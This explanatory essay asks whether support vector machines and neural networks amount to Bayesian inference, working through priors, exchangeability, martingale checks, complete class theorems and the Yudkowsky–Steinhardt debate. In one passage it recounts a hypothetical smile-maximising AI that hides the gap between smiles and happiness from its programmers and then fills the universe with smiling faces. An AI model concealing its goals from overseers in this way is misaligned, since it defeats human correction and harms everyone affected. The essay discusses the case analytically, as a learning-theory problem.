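# Do support vector machines and neural networks correspond to Bayesian priors, and does it matter for their reliability?

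## Priors, support vector machines and neural networks: the background

Machine learning means getting a computer to do a task by fitting it to examples instead of programming each step. Support vector machines and neural networks are two families of machine learning methods. To train either one, a person chooses a numerical measure of error on the examples, called a loss, and has a computer search for settings that make it small. In Bayesian inference, a person assigns a probability to each candidate explanation before looking at the examples, then updates those probabilities using the rules of probability. Researchers in statistics and AI disagree about whether training by minimizing a loss amounts to Bayesian inference, and about what would follow if it did.

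### Bayes' rule in one example

A gardener has an unlabeled packet of seeds from a supplier that sells two grades, ordinary and premium. Four in five packets are ordinary. Half of ordinary seeds germinate, compared with nine in ten premium seeds. The gardener sows three seeds and all three come up.

For a hypothesis h and data D, Bayes' rule is

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the data, which is 0.8 for ordinary and 0.2 for premium. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of what the gardener saw if the hypothesis is true, which is 0.5³ = 0.125 for ordinary and 0.9³ = 0.729 for premium. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.100 and 0.146, and their sum, 0.246, is P(D). Dividing each product by P(D) makes the results add up to one and gives the posterior, about 0.41 for ordinary and 0.59 for premium.

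The full Bayesian way to predict whether a fourth seed will germinate is to average the predictions of both hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. This gives 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.74, which is called the posterior predictive probability. A method that needs less computation uses only the most probable hypothesis, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Here the MAP estimate is "premium", which predicts 0.9. That is too high because it ignores the other hypothesis, which still has a 41% chance of being true.

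The prior matters a lot when data are few. If the two grades had been equally common, the same three seedlings would have raised the probability of "premium" to 0.85. More data usually shrink the difference, and ten seedlings out of ten would raise the probability to 0.99 even with the gardener's original prior. But more data only help if the hypotheses assign different probabilities to the data. If the two grades germinated equally well in spring and differed only in a cold autumn, their likelihoods would be equal and cancel, and the posterior would stay at 0.8 and 0.2 after any number of spring sowings.

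Hypotheses often form a continuum, as the possible parameter settings of a neural network do. The prior is then a density, and the sums become integrals. Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for large networks, which is one reason people settle for MAP estimates or approximations.

### How a support vector machine learns

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts cases into two classes. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers describing the case and y is +1 or −1. In the simplest version, the SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the class from the sign of f(x). The points where f(x) = 0 form a flat boundary, a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more.

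If a hyperplane can separate the two classes, usually infinitely many can. SVM training picks the one with the largest margin, meaning the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. The distance from a point x to the hyperplane is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Doubling both w and b does not move the boundary, so we can fix the scale by requiring |f(x)| = 1 at the nearest points. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximizing it is the same as minimizing ½‖w‖².

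Real classes overlap, so some examples have to fall on the wrong side. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to this case. The obvious goal, the fewest possible errors, runs into the trouble that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. They therefore charged each example for how far it fell short of the margin. The usual charge today is the hinge loss:

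max(0, 1 − y f(x))

An example with y f(x) = 2 is on the correct side with room to spare and costs nothing. At y f(x) = 0.4 the example is still on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and it costs 0.6. At y f(x) = −1 the prediction is wrong and the cost is 2. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training examples and C is a constant that the user picks. A large C buys fewer violations at the price of a narrow margin, and a small C does the reverse. (In their main text Cortes and Vapnik squared the summed shortfalls. The plain sum is now the textbook form.) The objective is convex, roughly a single bowl, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

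The last ingredient is the kernel. The best w turns out to be a weighted sum of training examples, and every example that lies safely beyond the margin has weight zero. The remaining examples are the support vectors. The classifier can then take the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b

so the inputs only ever appear in inner products. Replace each inner product by a kernel K(xᵢ, x), a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and the boundary can curve. With two-number inputs, for example, K(u, v) = (u·v)² equals the ordinary inner product of the longer lists (u₁², √2 u₁u₂, u₂²) and (v₁², √2 v₁v₂, v₂²). The machine draws a flat boundary among the squares and products, which is a curve among the original numbers, and never has to build the longer lists. The saving is large. Cortes and Vapnik point out that polynomials of degree four or five on 200 inputs may call for a space of a billion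 dimensions.

They also report that if a maximum-margin hyperplane separates the training data without error, its expected error rate on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. They found that this ratio could be as low as 0.03 on a real problem. The guarantee doesn't use a prior, but it assumes that the new example comes from the same source as the training examples.

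### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The weights, which may number in the billions, determine what the network computes.

Training begins with random weights, usually small draws from a bell curve. The randomness has a practical purpose: if two units in the same layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and stay copies of each other. The training program then takes a small random batch of examples, computes the loss on it, and works out by the chain rule of calculus how the loss would change with each weight. This calculation is back-propagation, which Cortes and Vapnik date to 1986. The program moves every weight a little in the direction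 that lowers the loss, takes another batch, and carries on, often for millions of steps. Writing θ for the weights, g for the gradient of the loss on the batch and η for the step size, one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is

θ ← θ − ηg

Many practitioners add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

For plain SGD, this is the same as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The penalty is a regulariser, a term that discourages some solutions, and it has the same form as the ½‖w‖² in the SVM objective.

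A neural network's loss surface has many low points, whereas an SVM's is shaped like a single bowl. Two training runs on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of batches, normally end with different weights and may give different predictions on new inputs.

### Inductive bias is not yet a prior

Training a support vector machine or a neural network does not require assigning a probability to any hypothesis. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) teaches both methods but leaves Bayesian inference to separate courses. Cortes and Vapnik allow for "a priori knowledge of the problem at hand", but users express it through the choice of kernel. Neural network training starts with weights drawn from a probability distribution, but practitioners choose that distribution to make training run smoothly, and the training procedure does not reweight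 it by a likelihood.

Like all learning methods, support vector machines (SVMs) and neural networks have an inductive bias. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples but differ elsewhere, so something other than fit must determine which one a method returns. For the SVM, this bias is plain from the objective. *Large-Scale Sequential Learning for Recommender and Engineering Systems* (2022) describes the SVM's regularisation term as "a bias towards large-margin hyperplanes". A network's bias is much harder to describe, and its sources probably include the architecture, the starting weights, the step size and the length of training.

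A prior is more specific than a preference because it gives each hypothesis a probability, not just a rank. Suppose a second gardener thinks 99 packets in 100 are ordinary. Before sowing, both gardeners rank "ordinary" first. After three seedlings, the first gardener has switched to "premium", while the second still gives "ordinary" a probability of 94%. Nobody could have predicted from the ranking alone that they would disagree. A prior also has to come before the data, but SVM users commonly try several values of C and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, so they adjust the strength of the preference after seeing some of the data.

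A learner may still behave as if it used a prior that nobody chose, which is called an implicit prior. Whether one exists is a mathematical question, and the presence of an inductive bias does not answer it.

### When the data change

The SVM guarantee above assumed that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, but often they do not. Suppose a supermarket trains a checkout camera to recognise fruit using pictures from its brightest shops, then installs the camera in all its shops, including poorly lit ones. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift. Here only the inputs have changed, because the pictures are darker but the correct label for each fruit is the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the supermarket instead reassigned the code for loose tomatoes to organic ones, the same picture would need a different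 answer, so the relation between input and output would have changed.

Covariate shift can cause errors when a camera is trained only on bright pictures and then used on dark ones. Training doesn't test its answers on dark pictures, so those answers depend on how training happened to extend the pattern, and therefore on the camera's inductive bias. Covariate shift wouldn't harm a camera that had the right answer for every possible picture, which is why it looks like the milder problem.

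### Yudkowsky and Steinhardt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, defends a strong version of the view that good learners are implicitly Bayesian. In *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), he argues from an analogy with physics. Suppose a mind begins with no information about some part of its surroundings and later has ten bits of it. In between, it must have met evidence and processed at least some of it in the direction that Bayes' rule prescribes. Otherwise the information would have come from nowhere, like work from an engine with no source of power. He concludes that any process that helps to find the truth must have at least a little Bayesian structure.

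This requirement is very weak. A fisherman who guesses tomorrow's weather from the evening sky meets it if he is right more often than chance, but this does not imply that there is a distribution over hypotheses from which Bayes' rule would yield his forecasts. Yudkowsky concedes part of this when he says that someone who knows that a process is Bayesian, without knowing how, has "nothing but a password".

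He is more definite about neural networks in a post from two days later. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, takes a network with a single central unit that gathers clues about an object: it speaks, it wears clothes, it has ten fingers. Naive Bayes is a method that treats such clues as independent of one another once the class of the object (human, say) is known. Under that assumption

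log odds of the class = log prior odds + Σ log likelihood ratio of each clue

and a unit that adds up suitably weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve performs exactly this calculation. *Probabilistic Learning*, from an AI textbook, gives the same identity from the other side: with every feature observed, Naive Bayes is the same model as logistic regression, which is what a single such unit computes. From here Yudkowsky generalises. If the neural-network approach works, he writes, it "will turn out to have Bayesian structure".

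The single-unit result is sound, but it is too narrow to support the generalisation. Its prior is a distribution over what the object might be, not over the weights the network might have had, and the result leaves open whether the training that produced those weights resembled Bayesian inference. The trained weights may not even match the Naive Bayes ones, because when clues overlap, as speech and clothing do, SGD will tend to find weights that predict better.

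Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took the opposite side in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). He uses "frequentist" for everything that is not Bayesian, which he admits is a simplification. He grants that many such methods correspond to a Bayesian method under a suitable prior, but credits the frequentist reasoning that picked it out. He adds that many others correspond to no prior at all and "nevertheless often perform quite well". The complete class theorem, a standard argument for the optimality of Bayesian methods, does not persuade him because it does not specify which prior to use.

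Yudkowsky replied in a comment under Steinhardt's essay that Bayesianism was meant as a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox, and that any frequentist algorithm that succeeds should have a Bayesian account of its success. The two men differ little in practice, as one of Steinhardt's test problems shows. The problem is to recover a million unknown coefficients, all but 100 of them zero, from about 10,000 measurements. Steinhardt argued that a standard method, which looks for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, does this easily, while Bayesian computation is hopeless. Yudkowsky said he would try much the same method, because he saw it as a good way to find a solution with high posterior probability. He thought only a failure with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge would count against the theory. Steinhardt replied that he had once held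 that view too, but had slowly concluded that it was not the most productive way to look at the world.

Another participant in the thread raised a harder case, the FCI algorithm, which infers the structure of a causal graph by testing which variables are independent. His example had four continuous variables, where A is independent of B, C is independent of D, and no other independences hold. He knew of nobody who could write down the likelihood for that model without restricting the distributions further, and Bayes' rule can't be applied without a likelihood. Someone else sketched a Bayesian treatment for variables with two values each, but called it "completely unscalable". The participant who had raised FCI replied that this was a different problem from his. Neither had shown that a Bayesian version of the original was impossible. A claim that a method matches no prior can mean that someone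 has proved none exists, or only that nobody has found one yet, and the two are easy to confuse.

For each method, then, we need to ask whether some prior reproduces what the trained model does, exactly or nearly. Yudkowsky's comment also raised the question of what such a match is worth. He asked how Steinhardt's favoured algorithm would deal with an AI built to maximise smiles. In every past case, the AI produced smiles by making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it realises that it would do better to hide from its programmers the difference between producing smiles and making people happy, and it eventually fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky doubted that a guarantee based on the AI's past good behaviour would give any information about this later behaviour. His own suggestion, which he called very rough, was a Bayesian system that learns what people value and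 refers ambiguous cases to its programmers. Steinhardt offered a sketch based on guarantees that need no prior.

The example is an awkward case of distribution shift, because the system's own growth creates the new conditions and the system can tamper with the record. It is also difficult for Bayesians, because "people want to be happy" and "people want smiles" fit the past cases equally well. As with the two grades of seed in spring, the likelihoods are equal, so the odds between the hypotheses stay where the prior set them. A Bayesian system that still gives both substantial probability can detect that they now recommend different actions, and ask which is right. A system that acts on its MAP estimate ignores the other hypothesis and so misses the disagreement, as does one whose prior gave the right hypothesis almost no probability.

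## What it can mean for a learner to correspond to a prior

Someone who calls a learning method "implicitly Bayesian" may mean any of four things, each requiring a prior to reproduce more of the trained model's behaviour than the one before. Whether such a prior exists depends on which of the four they mean.

The weakest correspondence is a maximum a posteriori (MAP) match, in which training returns the most probable settings under some prior and likelihood. This matches the learner only to the peak of the posterior, and the rest of the posterior could have any shape.

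In a decision match, the learner chooses the same action as a Bayesian who starts with some prior, sees the same examples and minimizes expected loss over the whole posterior. The match holds only at one sample size, so the prior that matches the learner at 100 examples may not match it at 200.

A predictive match takes away that freedom. One prior, fixed before the first example, yields the learner's predictive probabilities after every number of examples.

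A belief match also requires this prior to reflect what someone has reason to believe about the problem before seeing any data. No theorem about the learner can establish this, because it depends on the problem and on what people know about it.

The same learner can match different priors in different senses, as a coin shows. The usual priors for the unknown probability p that a coin lands heads are the Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1), so Beta(1, 1) is flat, and Beta(a, a) gathers around one half as a grows. After x heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives

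posterior predictive probability of heads = (x + a) / (n + a + b)

MAP estimate of p = (x + a − 1) / (n + a + b − 2)

Suppose a program forecasts heads with probability (x + 1)/(n + 2) after x heads in n tosses, a rule that goes back to Laplace. This is the predictive probability under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), but it is also the MAP estimate under Beta(2, 2), which favours fair coins. Which prior the program corresponds to therefore depends on whether its forecasts are matched to predictive probabilities or to MAP estimates.

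A learner can also match the MAP estimate under some prior without matching the predictions of any sensible prior. The observed frequency of heads, x/n, is the MAP estimate under the flat prior. Used as a forecast, it gives tails a probability of zero after a single head. A prior that gave the same forecast would have to put all its probability on two-headed and two-tailed coins, and it would be refuted as soon as the coin had landed both ways.

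### A sense in which every forecaster is Bayesian

Consider a gambler who thinks that luck evens out. He gives the first toss even odds. After that he gives heads a probability of 0.3 if the last toss was heads and 0.7 if it was tails. Multiplying his forecasts together gives two heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, heads then tails 0.35, tails then heads 0.35, and two tails 0.15. The same multiplication works for a sequence of any length:

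P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Conditioning on a first head gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.35) = 0.3, the forecast he started with. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, cite Ionescu-Tulcea's general theorem. Any complete set of one-step forecasts fixes exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences, and the forecasts are its conditional probabilities.

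To describe this with a prior and a likelihood, we can treat each infinite sequence of tosses as a hypothesis. Its likelihood is one if it begins with the observed tosses and zero otherwise. Updating then means ruling out the sequences that don't match and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, and the gambler's forecasts are posterior predictive probabilities.

This match is exact, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster learns well, because the prior is only the list of forecasts written in another form. A second gambler who expects streaks also matches a prior exactly, and so does a program that takes its forecasts from the digits in a phone book. To have any content, Yudkowsky's claim that every successful method has Bayesian structure must mean more than that such a match exists.

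### De Finetti's theorem

The claim that a learner corresponds to a prior is more substantive when the hypotheses have to be simpler than whole sequences. For a coin, the natural hypotheses are the possible values of p, the probability of heads. Each hypothesis treats the tosses as independent, with the same p for every toss. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found the exact condition under which a forecaster has a prior over these hypotheses.

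The condition is exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability stays the same when someone shuffles finitely many of its terms. De Finetti's theorem states that if an infinite sequence of heads and tails is exchangeable, then there is a prior π over p such that every particular sequence of n tosses with x heads has probability

∫ pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ dπ(p)

There is only one such π. The theorem also applies to observations other than coin tosses. In the general case, a probability distribution F replaces p, and π is a prior over all the distributions the observations might have. A training example, consisting of an input and a label, can count as one observation, so the theorem covers the ordinary setting in which someone samples labelled examples at random.

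Such a prior is guaranteed only when the sequence is infinite. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and someone draws both, one after the other. White then black has the same probability as black then white, so the draws are exchangeable. But two draws of the same colour are impossible, and no prior over p can reproduce that, because any mixture of coins gives some probability to a repeat.

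De Finetti intended exchangeability as a person's judgement about data, not as a claim about how the world produces them, as Fortini and Petrone stress. When someone draws balls with replacement from an urn of unknown composition, the composition is fixed, and nobody picked it at random from a prior. The person who treats the draws as exchangeable has judged that their order carries no information, and the prior over compositions follows from that judgement.

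An existing forecaster is exchangeable exactly when it meets two conditions at every stage. Its forecast must not depend on the order of past observations, and, given the past, it must assign the same probability to the next two observations in either order. The gambler's forecasts are not exchangeable, because he gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 and heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245. Both sequences contain two heads, so no prior over the bias of a coin can produce his forecasts.

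That verdict depends on which hypotheses are considered. The gambler's forecasts match a prior that puts all its weight on one Markov chain, a process in which each outcome depends only on the one before it. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for such processes, in which counts of transitions between outcomes replace counts of outcomes. Since a learner always has a prior over whole sequences, anyone who claims that it "has no prior" needs to specify a set of hypotheses.

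If a forecaster is exchangeable, its prior can be recovered from its forecasts alone, using a procedure that Fortini and Petrone describe. A first observation is drawn from the forecaster's own forecast and fed back in as data, a second is drawn from the updated forecast, and so on for a long time. The share of heads settles near some value, which is one draw from the prior. Many such runs give a picture of the whole prior. For Laplace's rule, their values spread evenly between zero and one. Starting the runs after some real data gives the posterior instead.

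### The martingale condition

Exchangeability has a consequence that is often easier to check. The forecaster's expected next forecast, computed from its own present probabilities, must equal its present forecast. A sequence with this property is a martingale. Writing pₙ for the probability of heads on the next toss after n tosses,

E[pₙ₊₁ | first n tosses] = pₙ

The average of the next forecast is the current probability that the toss after next will be heads. Under exchangeability, this equals the probability that the next toss will be heads, which is pₙ.

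The gardener with the unlabeled seed packet satisfies this condition. After three seedlings from three seeds, her forecast that the fourth will germinate is 0.74. If it does, her forecast for the fifth rises to 0.79, and if it fails, her forecast drops to 0.59. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.74 and 0.26, these two forecasts average 0.74, which is her current forecast. If she expected her forecast to rise, she should already have raised it. The gambler violates the condition, because after a head he forecasts a 0.3 probability of another head, but his expected next forecast is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

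The check requires only forecasts, so it is useful for systems whose internal workings nobody can read, and researchers have applied it to language models. A forecaster that fails the check is not exchangeable and has no prior over independent, identically distributed sources, but passing does not prove exchangeability, because the forecaster may still depend on the order of its data.

### Learning in a single pass

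SGD can show both outcomes on the coin. Suppose a program keeps one number p as its forecast of heads, and codes heads as 1 and tails as 0. After each toss y it takes one step down the gradient of the squared error ½(p − y)². With step size η the update is

p ← p + η (y − p)

One-pass SGD that starts at p = 0.5 and uses a step of 1/(n + 2) for the nth toss is exactly Bayesian under the flat prior, because its updates are equivalent to Laplace's rule. The forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.67 and back to 0.5 after a head then a tail, and from 0.5 to 0.33 and back to 0.5 after a tail then a head.

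If the step size stays at 0.1, as it might when someone trains a network, a head then a tail gives 0.495, while a tail then a head gives 0.505. The later toss counts for more, so the rule is not exchangeable. It still passes the martingale test, because y equals p on average under the program's own forecast, so the expected correction is zero.

Fortini and Petrone apply this reasoning to a rule closer to practical machine learning. They take a single logistic unit, like the one in Yudkowsky's Naive Bayes example, whose S-shaped curve gives the probability g(x, β) when its weights are β. Each labelled example arrives once, and the weights move by

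βₙ = βₙ₋₁ + (c/n) (yₙ − g(xₙ, βₙ₋₁)) xₙ

where c is a constant. The result depends on the order of the examples, so no prior over fixed weights matches it exactly. But they prove that if the examples really came from the unit's own forecasts, the weights would settle down to a random limit. From then on the labels would behave almost as if someone had drawn a fixed set of weights from a prior and generated every label from it. They call such a sequence asymptotically exchangeable. At every stage the current weights equal the expected value of that limit given the data so far. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a known distribution and stay within a bounded range.

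The result also gives a measure of uncertainty that ordinary SGD lacks. When n is large and the inputs vary in every direction, the posterior for the limiting weights is roughly a bell curve centred on βₙ. A user can compute its spread from the sizes of the corrections the algorithm has made, and so can attach error bars without writing down a prior or knowing the distribution of the inputs.

The logistic unit's weights form a martingale, but its forecasts do not, because the average of an S-shaped curve's values at two points generally differs from its value at the average of those points. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) therefore lists this algorithm among those that break the martingale condition.

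Fortini and Petrone's other example keeps the condition and still depends on order. Suppose the gardener sows one seed from each of many packets, to learn what share of the supplier's packets are premium. Newton's algorithm, named after the statistician Michael Newton, starts from a guess g. For each seed it uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the seed's packet was premium, then moves g part of the way towards that probability:

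g ← (1 − αₙ) g + αₙ P(premium | seed n)

With g = 0.2 at the start and αₙ = 1/(n + 1), g ends at 0.19 if the first seed germinates and the second fails, and at 0.15 if the order is reversed. A full Bayesian analysis would give the same answer for both orders. Newton and his colleagues proposed the shortcut because the full analysis becomes intractable in larger problems. In practice, the two methods often give similar answers. Under the algorithm's own forecasts, the expected value of g after each seed equals its current value, so the martingale condition holds at every step, and the sequence is again exchangeable in the limit. Nobody can write down the resulting prior, but the simulation described above can sample from it.

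Battiston and Cappello widen the class further by letting the expected next forecast drift from the present one, as long as the expected total of all the drifts is finite. They show that the rule is still exchangeable in the limit. Kernel density estimators, which predict new observations near old ones, qualify with suitable settings, and so does an online version of the random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

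Being Bayesian in the limit is thus a common and weak property. The coin program with its step fixed at 0.1 also has it. Under the program's own probabilities, its forecasts are a martingale between zero and one, so they must converge. They can converge only to zero or one, because at any p strictly between those values, every toss moves the forecast by a noticeable amount. The prior in the limit therefore consists entirely of two-headed and two-tailed coins, which nobody using the program would have chosen. Convergence is also guaranteed only when the tosses follow the program's forecasts. With a real fair coin, the forecast keeps wandering around one half with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

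These results also don't cover how people usually train networks. Under the log loss, the expected correction to a deeper network's weights is also zero when the labels are drawn from the network's own forecasts. But Fortini and Petrone's proof also needs bounds on the size of the corrections, and they establish those only for the single unit. Most training also goes through the data many times. On a second pass the labels are already known, so they are not new draws from a forecast and the argument does not apply.

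### Wald's complete class theorem

A support vector machine outputs a class instead of a probability, so none of these tests applies to it directly. Its decisions could still match those of a Bayesian. The best-known argument that good decisions must be Bayesian comes from Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s.

Wald judged a decision rule by its risk, the average loss it would incur over repeated samples if the world were in a given state. This risk usually varies from state to state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a rule that nothing dominates is admissible. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, described a class of rules such that, "under some weak conditions", for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it has risk at least as low in every state.

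The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the statistician may pick between rules at random, and that the set of achievable risks is bounded and includes its boundary. Then every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, meaning that it minimises the average risk under some prior over the states. Any rule that is not a Bayes rule is dominated by one that is.

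The case of two states shows why. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states, R₁ and R₂. The points fill a convex region because the statistician can randomise between rules. An admissible rule sits on the lower-left edge, where neither risk can fall without the other rising. Because the region is convex, a straight line can touch it at that point and leave the whole region on one side. The line is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ = constant, with w₁ and w₂ at least zero. Scaled to add up to one, these weights are a prior, and the rule has the lowest average risk under it. The weights give the rate at which the rule trades risk in one state against risk in the other.

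Most real problems have infinitely many states, and complete class theorems for them need substantive conditions. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald treats the problem as a game between the statistician and an opponent. Before proving anything about complete classes, he sets out assumptions about the possible distributions, the losses, the costs of experimenting and the available rules. A typical modern condition is that the available rules form a compact set, so that a sequence of better and better rules has a limit among them, and that the risk does not jump upwards at the limit.

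When such conditions fail, an admissible rule may not be a Bayes rule. Suppose someone measures a quantity that could be any real number, once and with normally distributed error, and has to estimate it under squared error. Reporting the measurement is admissible, but it isn't the Bayes rule for any prior whose total probability is one. The Bayes rules for normal priors only approach it as the priors get wider.

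### A prior that changes with the number of tosses

The theorem promises a prior for a given problem, and the number of observations is part of the problem. Suppose a statistician will toss a coin n times and then estimate p, with squared error as the loss. She wants the estimate whose worst-case risk is lowest, which statisticians call the minimax estimate. If x is the number of heads, it is

(x + √n/2) / (n + √n)

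This is the posterior mean under a Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior, which you can check by setting a and b to √n/2 in the formula for Beta priors. Its risk is 1 / (4(√n + 1)²) for every p, so it is also minimax. A rule with a smaller worst-case risk would have a smaller risk at every p, and therefore a smaller average risk under the same prior, but the posterior mean already has the smallest possible average risk.

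The estimate is reasonable. With four tosses, its risk is 0.028 for every coin, while the risk of the plain frequency x/n reaches 0.063 for a fair coin. With 100 tosses, the estimate's risk is 0.0021 and the frequency's risk for a fair coin is 0.0025, but the frequency has lower risk for any coin with p below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

But the prior depends on how many tosses the statistician plans to make. For four tosses it is Beta(1, 1), which gives a 20% probability that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For 100 tosses it is Beta(5, 5), which gives a 47% probability for the same range. Deciding to toss a coin more often is no evidence that it is fair, so a prior that expressed her real opinion about the coin would not change with n. This prior changes because it is a by-product of making the risk the same for every p, which requires a pull towards one half that grows with √n.

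No single prior produces the minimax estimates for every n, either. Forecasts from a single prior would have to be a martingale. After one toss that lands heads, the minimax estimate is 0.75. After a second toss it becomes 0.79 if that toss is also heads and 0.50 if it is tails, so its expected value is 0.72 rather than 0.75. A theorem by Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker, which Fortini and Petrone report, also rules out a single prior. If the forecast is a straight-line function of the share of heads at every n, the prior must be a Beta distribution with the same a and b throughout. The minimax estimate is a straight-line function at every n, but its a and b grow with n. It therefore has a decision match at every sample size but no predictive match with any prior.

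### Estimating several quantities at once

The coin estimate was admissible, but knowing its prior did little to explain why anyone should use it. In another famous case, asking whether an estimate was admissible revealed an unsuspected fault. Suppose someone measures d unrelated quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the total squared error of these estimates averages d, whatever the true values.

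Charles Stein proved in 1956 that this estimate is inadmissible when d is three or more. In 1961 he and Willard James published an explicit rule that beats it. If x is the list of measurements and ‖x‖² the sum of their squares, the James–Stein estimate is

(1 − (d − 2)/‖x‖²) x

With ten measurements whose squares add up to 20, each is multiplied by 0.6. For d quantities, the average total error is below d whatever the true values are. If there are ten quantities and all of them are zero, the average total error falls from 10 to 2. The improvement is tiny when the true values are far from zero. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of one unusually large quantity can get worse while the others improve.

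The obvious estimate looks like the Bayesian answer of someone with no prior opinion, because it is the limit of the posterior means as bell-curve priors get wider. This limit is admissible in one or two dimensions but not in three or more. So a prior that seems to express ignorance about each quantity separately can be a poor choice for all of them together.

The James–Stein estimate also has a Bayesian reading. If each true value came from a bell curve around zero with variance τ², the posterior mean would multiply every measurement by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). James and Stein's formula has the same form but replaces 1/(1 + τ²) with (d − 2)/‖x‖², which amounts to estimating the width of the prior from the measurements. A distribution fitted this way is not a prior by the definition used here. Fitting it is similar to tuning the constant C of a support vector machine on held-out examples. The estimate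 is also not admissible. When ‖x‖² is below d − 2, the multiplier is negative and flips the sign of every measurement, and replacing a negative multiplier with zero gives a rule that dominates the estimate.

### What the theorem is worth

Some statisticians thought the study of admissibility led from long-run error rates to personal probability. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) described statistics based on personal probabilities as a natural late development of the ideas of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who had judged methods by how often they err. He acknowledged that this view was controversial and did not claim that mathematics had settled it.

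Steinhardt thinks the theorem offers much less, since it leaves the choice of prior open. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* he compares Bayes rules to local optima, points that no small change improves, and warns that "many of those local optima will be horrible". He would rather have a slightly improvable rule that is close to the best than an unimprovable one that is far from it. He argues that methods such as minimax at least give the user a way to find a good rule.

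The coin example supports his point. A rule that ignores the tosses and always estimates p as 0.5 is a Bayes rule, for a prior that puts all its weight on a fair coin. It is also admissible, because its risk is zero when the coin is fair, and any rule that did as well there would have to give 0.5 every time. But for a coin with p = 0.9, its squared error is 0.16 after any number of tosses, while the observed frequency after 100 tosses has an average squared error of 0.0009. Showing that a rule is admissible therefore doesn't show that it estimates well.

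Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the theorem still counts against non-Bayesian rules, since it shows that they give answers that are wrong in themselves. He also said that he understood this theorem less well than the other standard arguments for Bayesian reasoning, and that his view did not depend on it much. He said he would change his mind about the theorem if someone showed that the Bayesian rule wins only unfairly, in the way that "buy the winning lottery ticket" beats every sensible financial plan even though nobody could have worked it out. He thought Steinhardt had not shown this. Steinhardt replied that minimax rules are also local optima, have other useful properties, and lead directly to actions.

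The reply is somewhat persuasive when the dominating rule is known. James and Stein gave users of the obvious estimate an easily computed formula with lower total risk whatever the true values are, so anyone who cares about total squared error has a reason to switch. The reply is less persuasive when the theorem only guarantees that some better rule exists. If the conditions hold, a trained network is very probably dominated by some Bayes rule, but nobody knows how to find that rule, and the improvement might be tiny. The theorem also compares average losses over repeated samples, so the dominated rule may still do better on a particular dataset.

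Steinhardt's objection is about choosing a rule, while Yudkowsky's reply is about criticising a rule already chosen. The theorem helps a little with criticising a rule but hardly at all with choosing one.

### Matching any forecaster's score

A newer result about sequential forecasts needs none of Wald's conditions. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, considers an unknown source that produces a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. The source can be any member of an arbitrary set C. He scores a forecaster by its total expected log loss over n symbols, in bits, minus that of a forecaster who knows the source.

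Take any forecaster at all, Bayesian or not. Ryabko proves that there is a Bayesian mixture of countably many sources in C whose total loss exceeds that forecaster's by at most

8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

whichever source in C is the true one. For a million symbols the main term is about 160 bits, or less than two ten-thousandths of a bit per symbol. The mixture matches the forecaster's score and need not make the same forecasts, so this is weaker than a predictive match. It also tells nobody how to pick a prior in advance, because the construction starts from the forecaster that the mixture has to equal. Steinhardt's objection to Wald's theorem applies here as well.

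This result requires the true source to be in C. Ryabko's second theorem covers the case where the data can come from any source, so the Bayesian model may be misspecified. He treats the members of C as experts and looks for a forecaster that keeps up with the best of them. For some sets C such a forecaster exists, but every Bayesian mixture of the experts falls behind by a fixed amount per symbol, however long the sequence.

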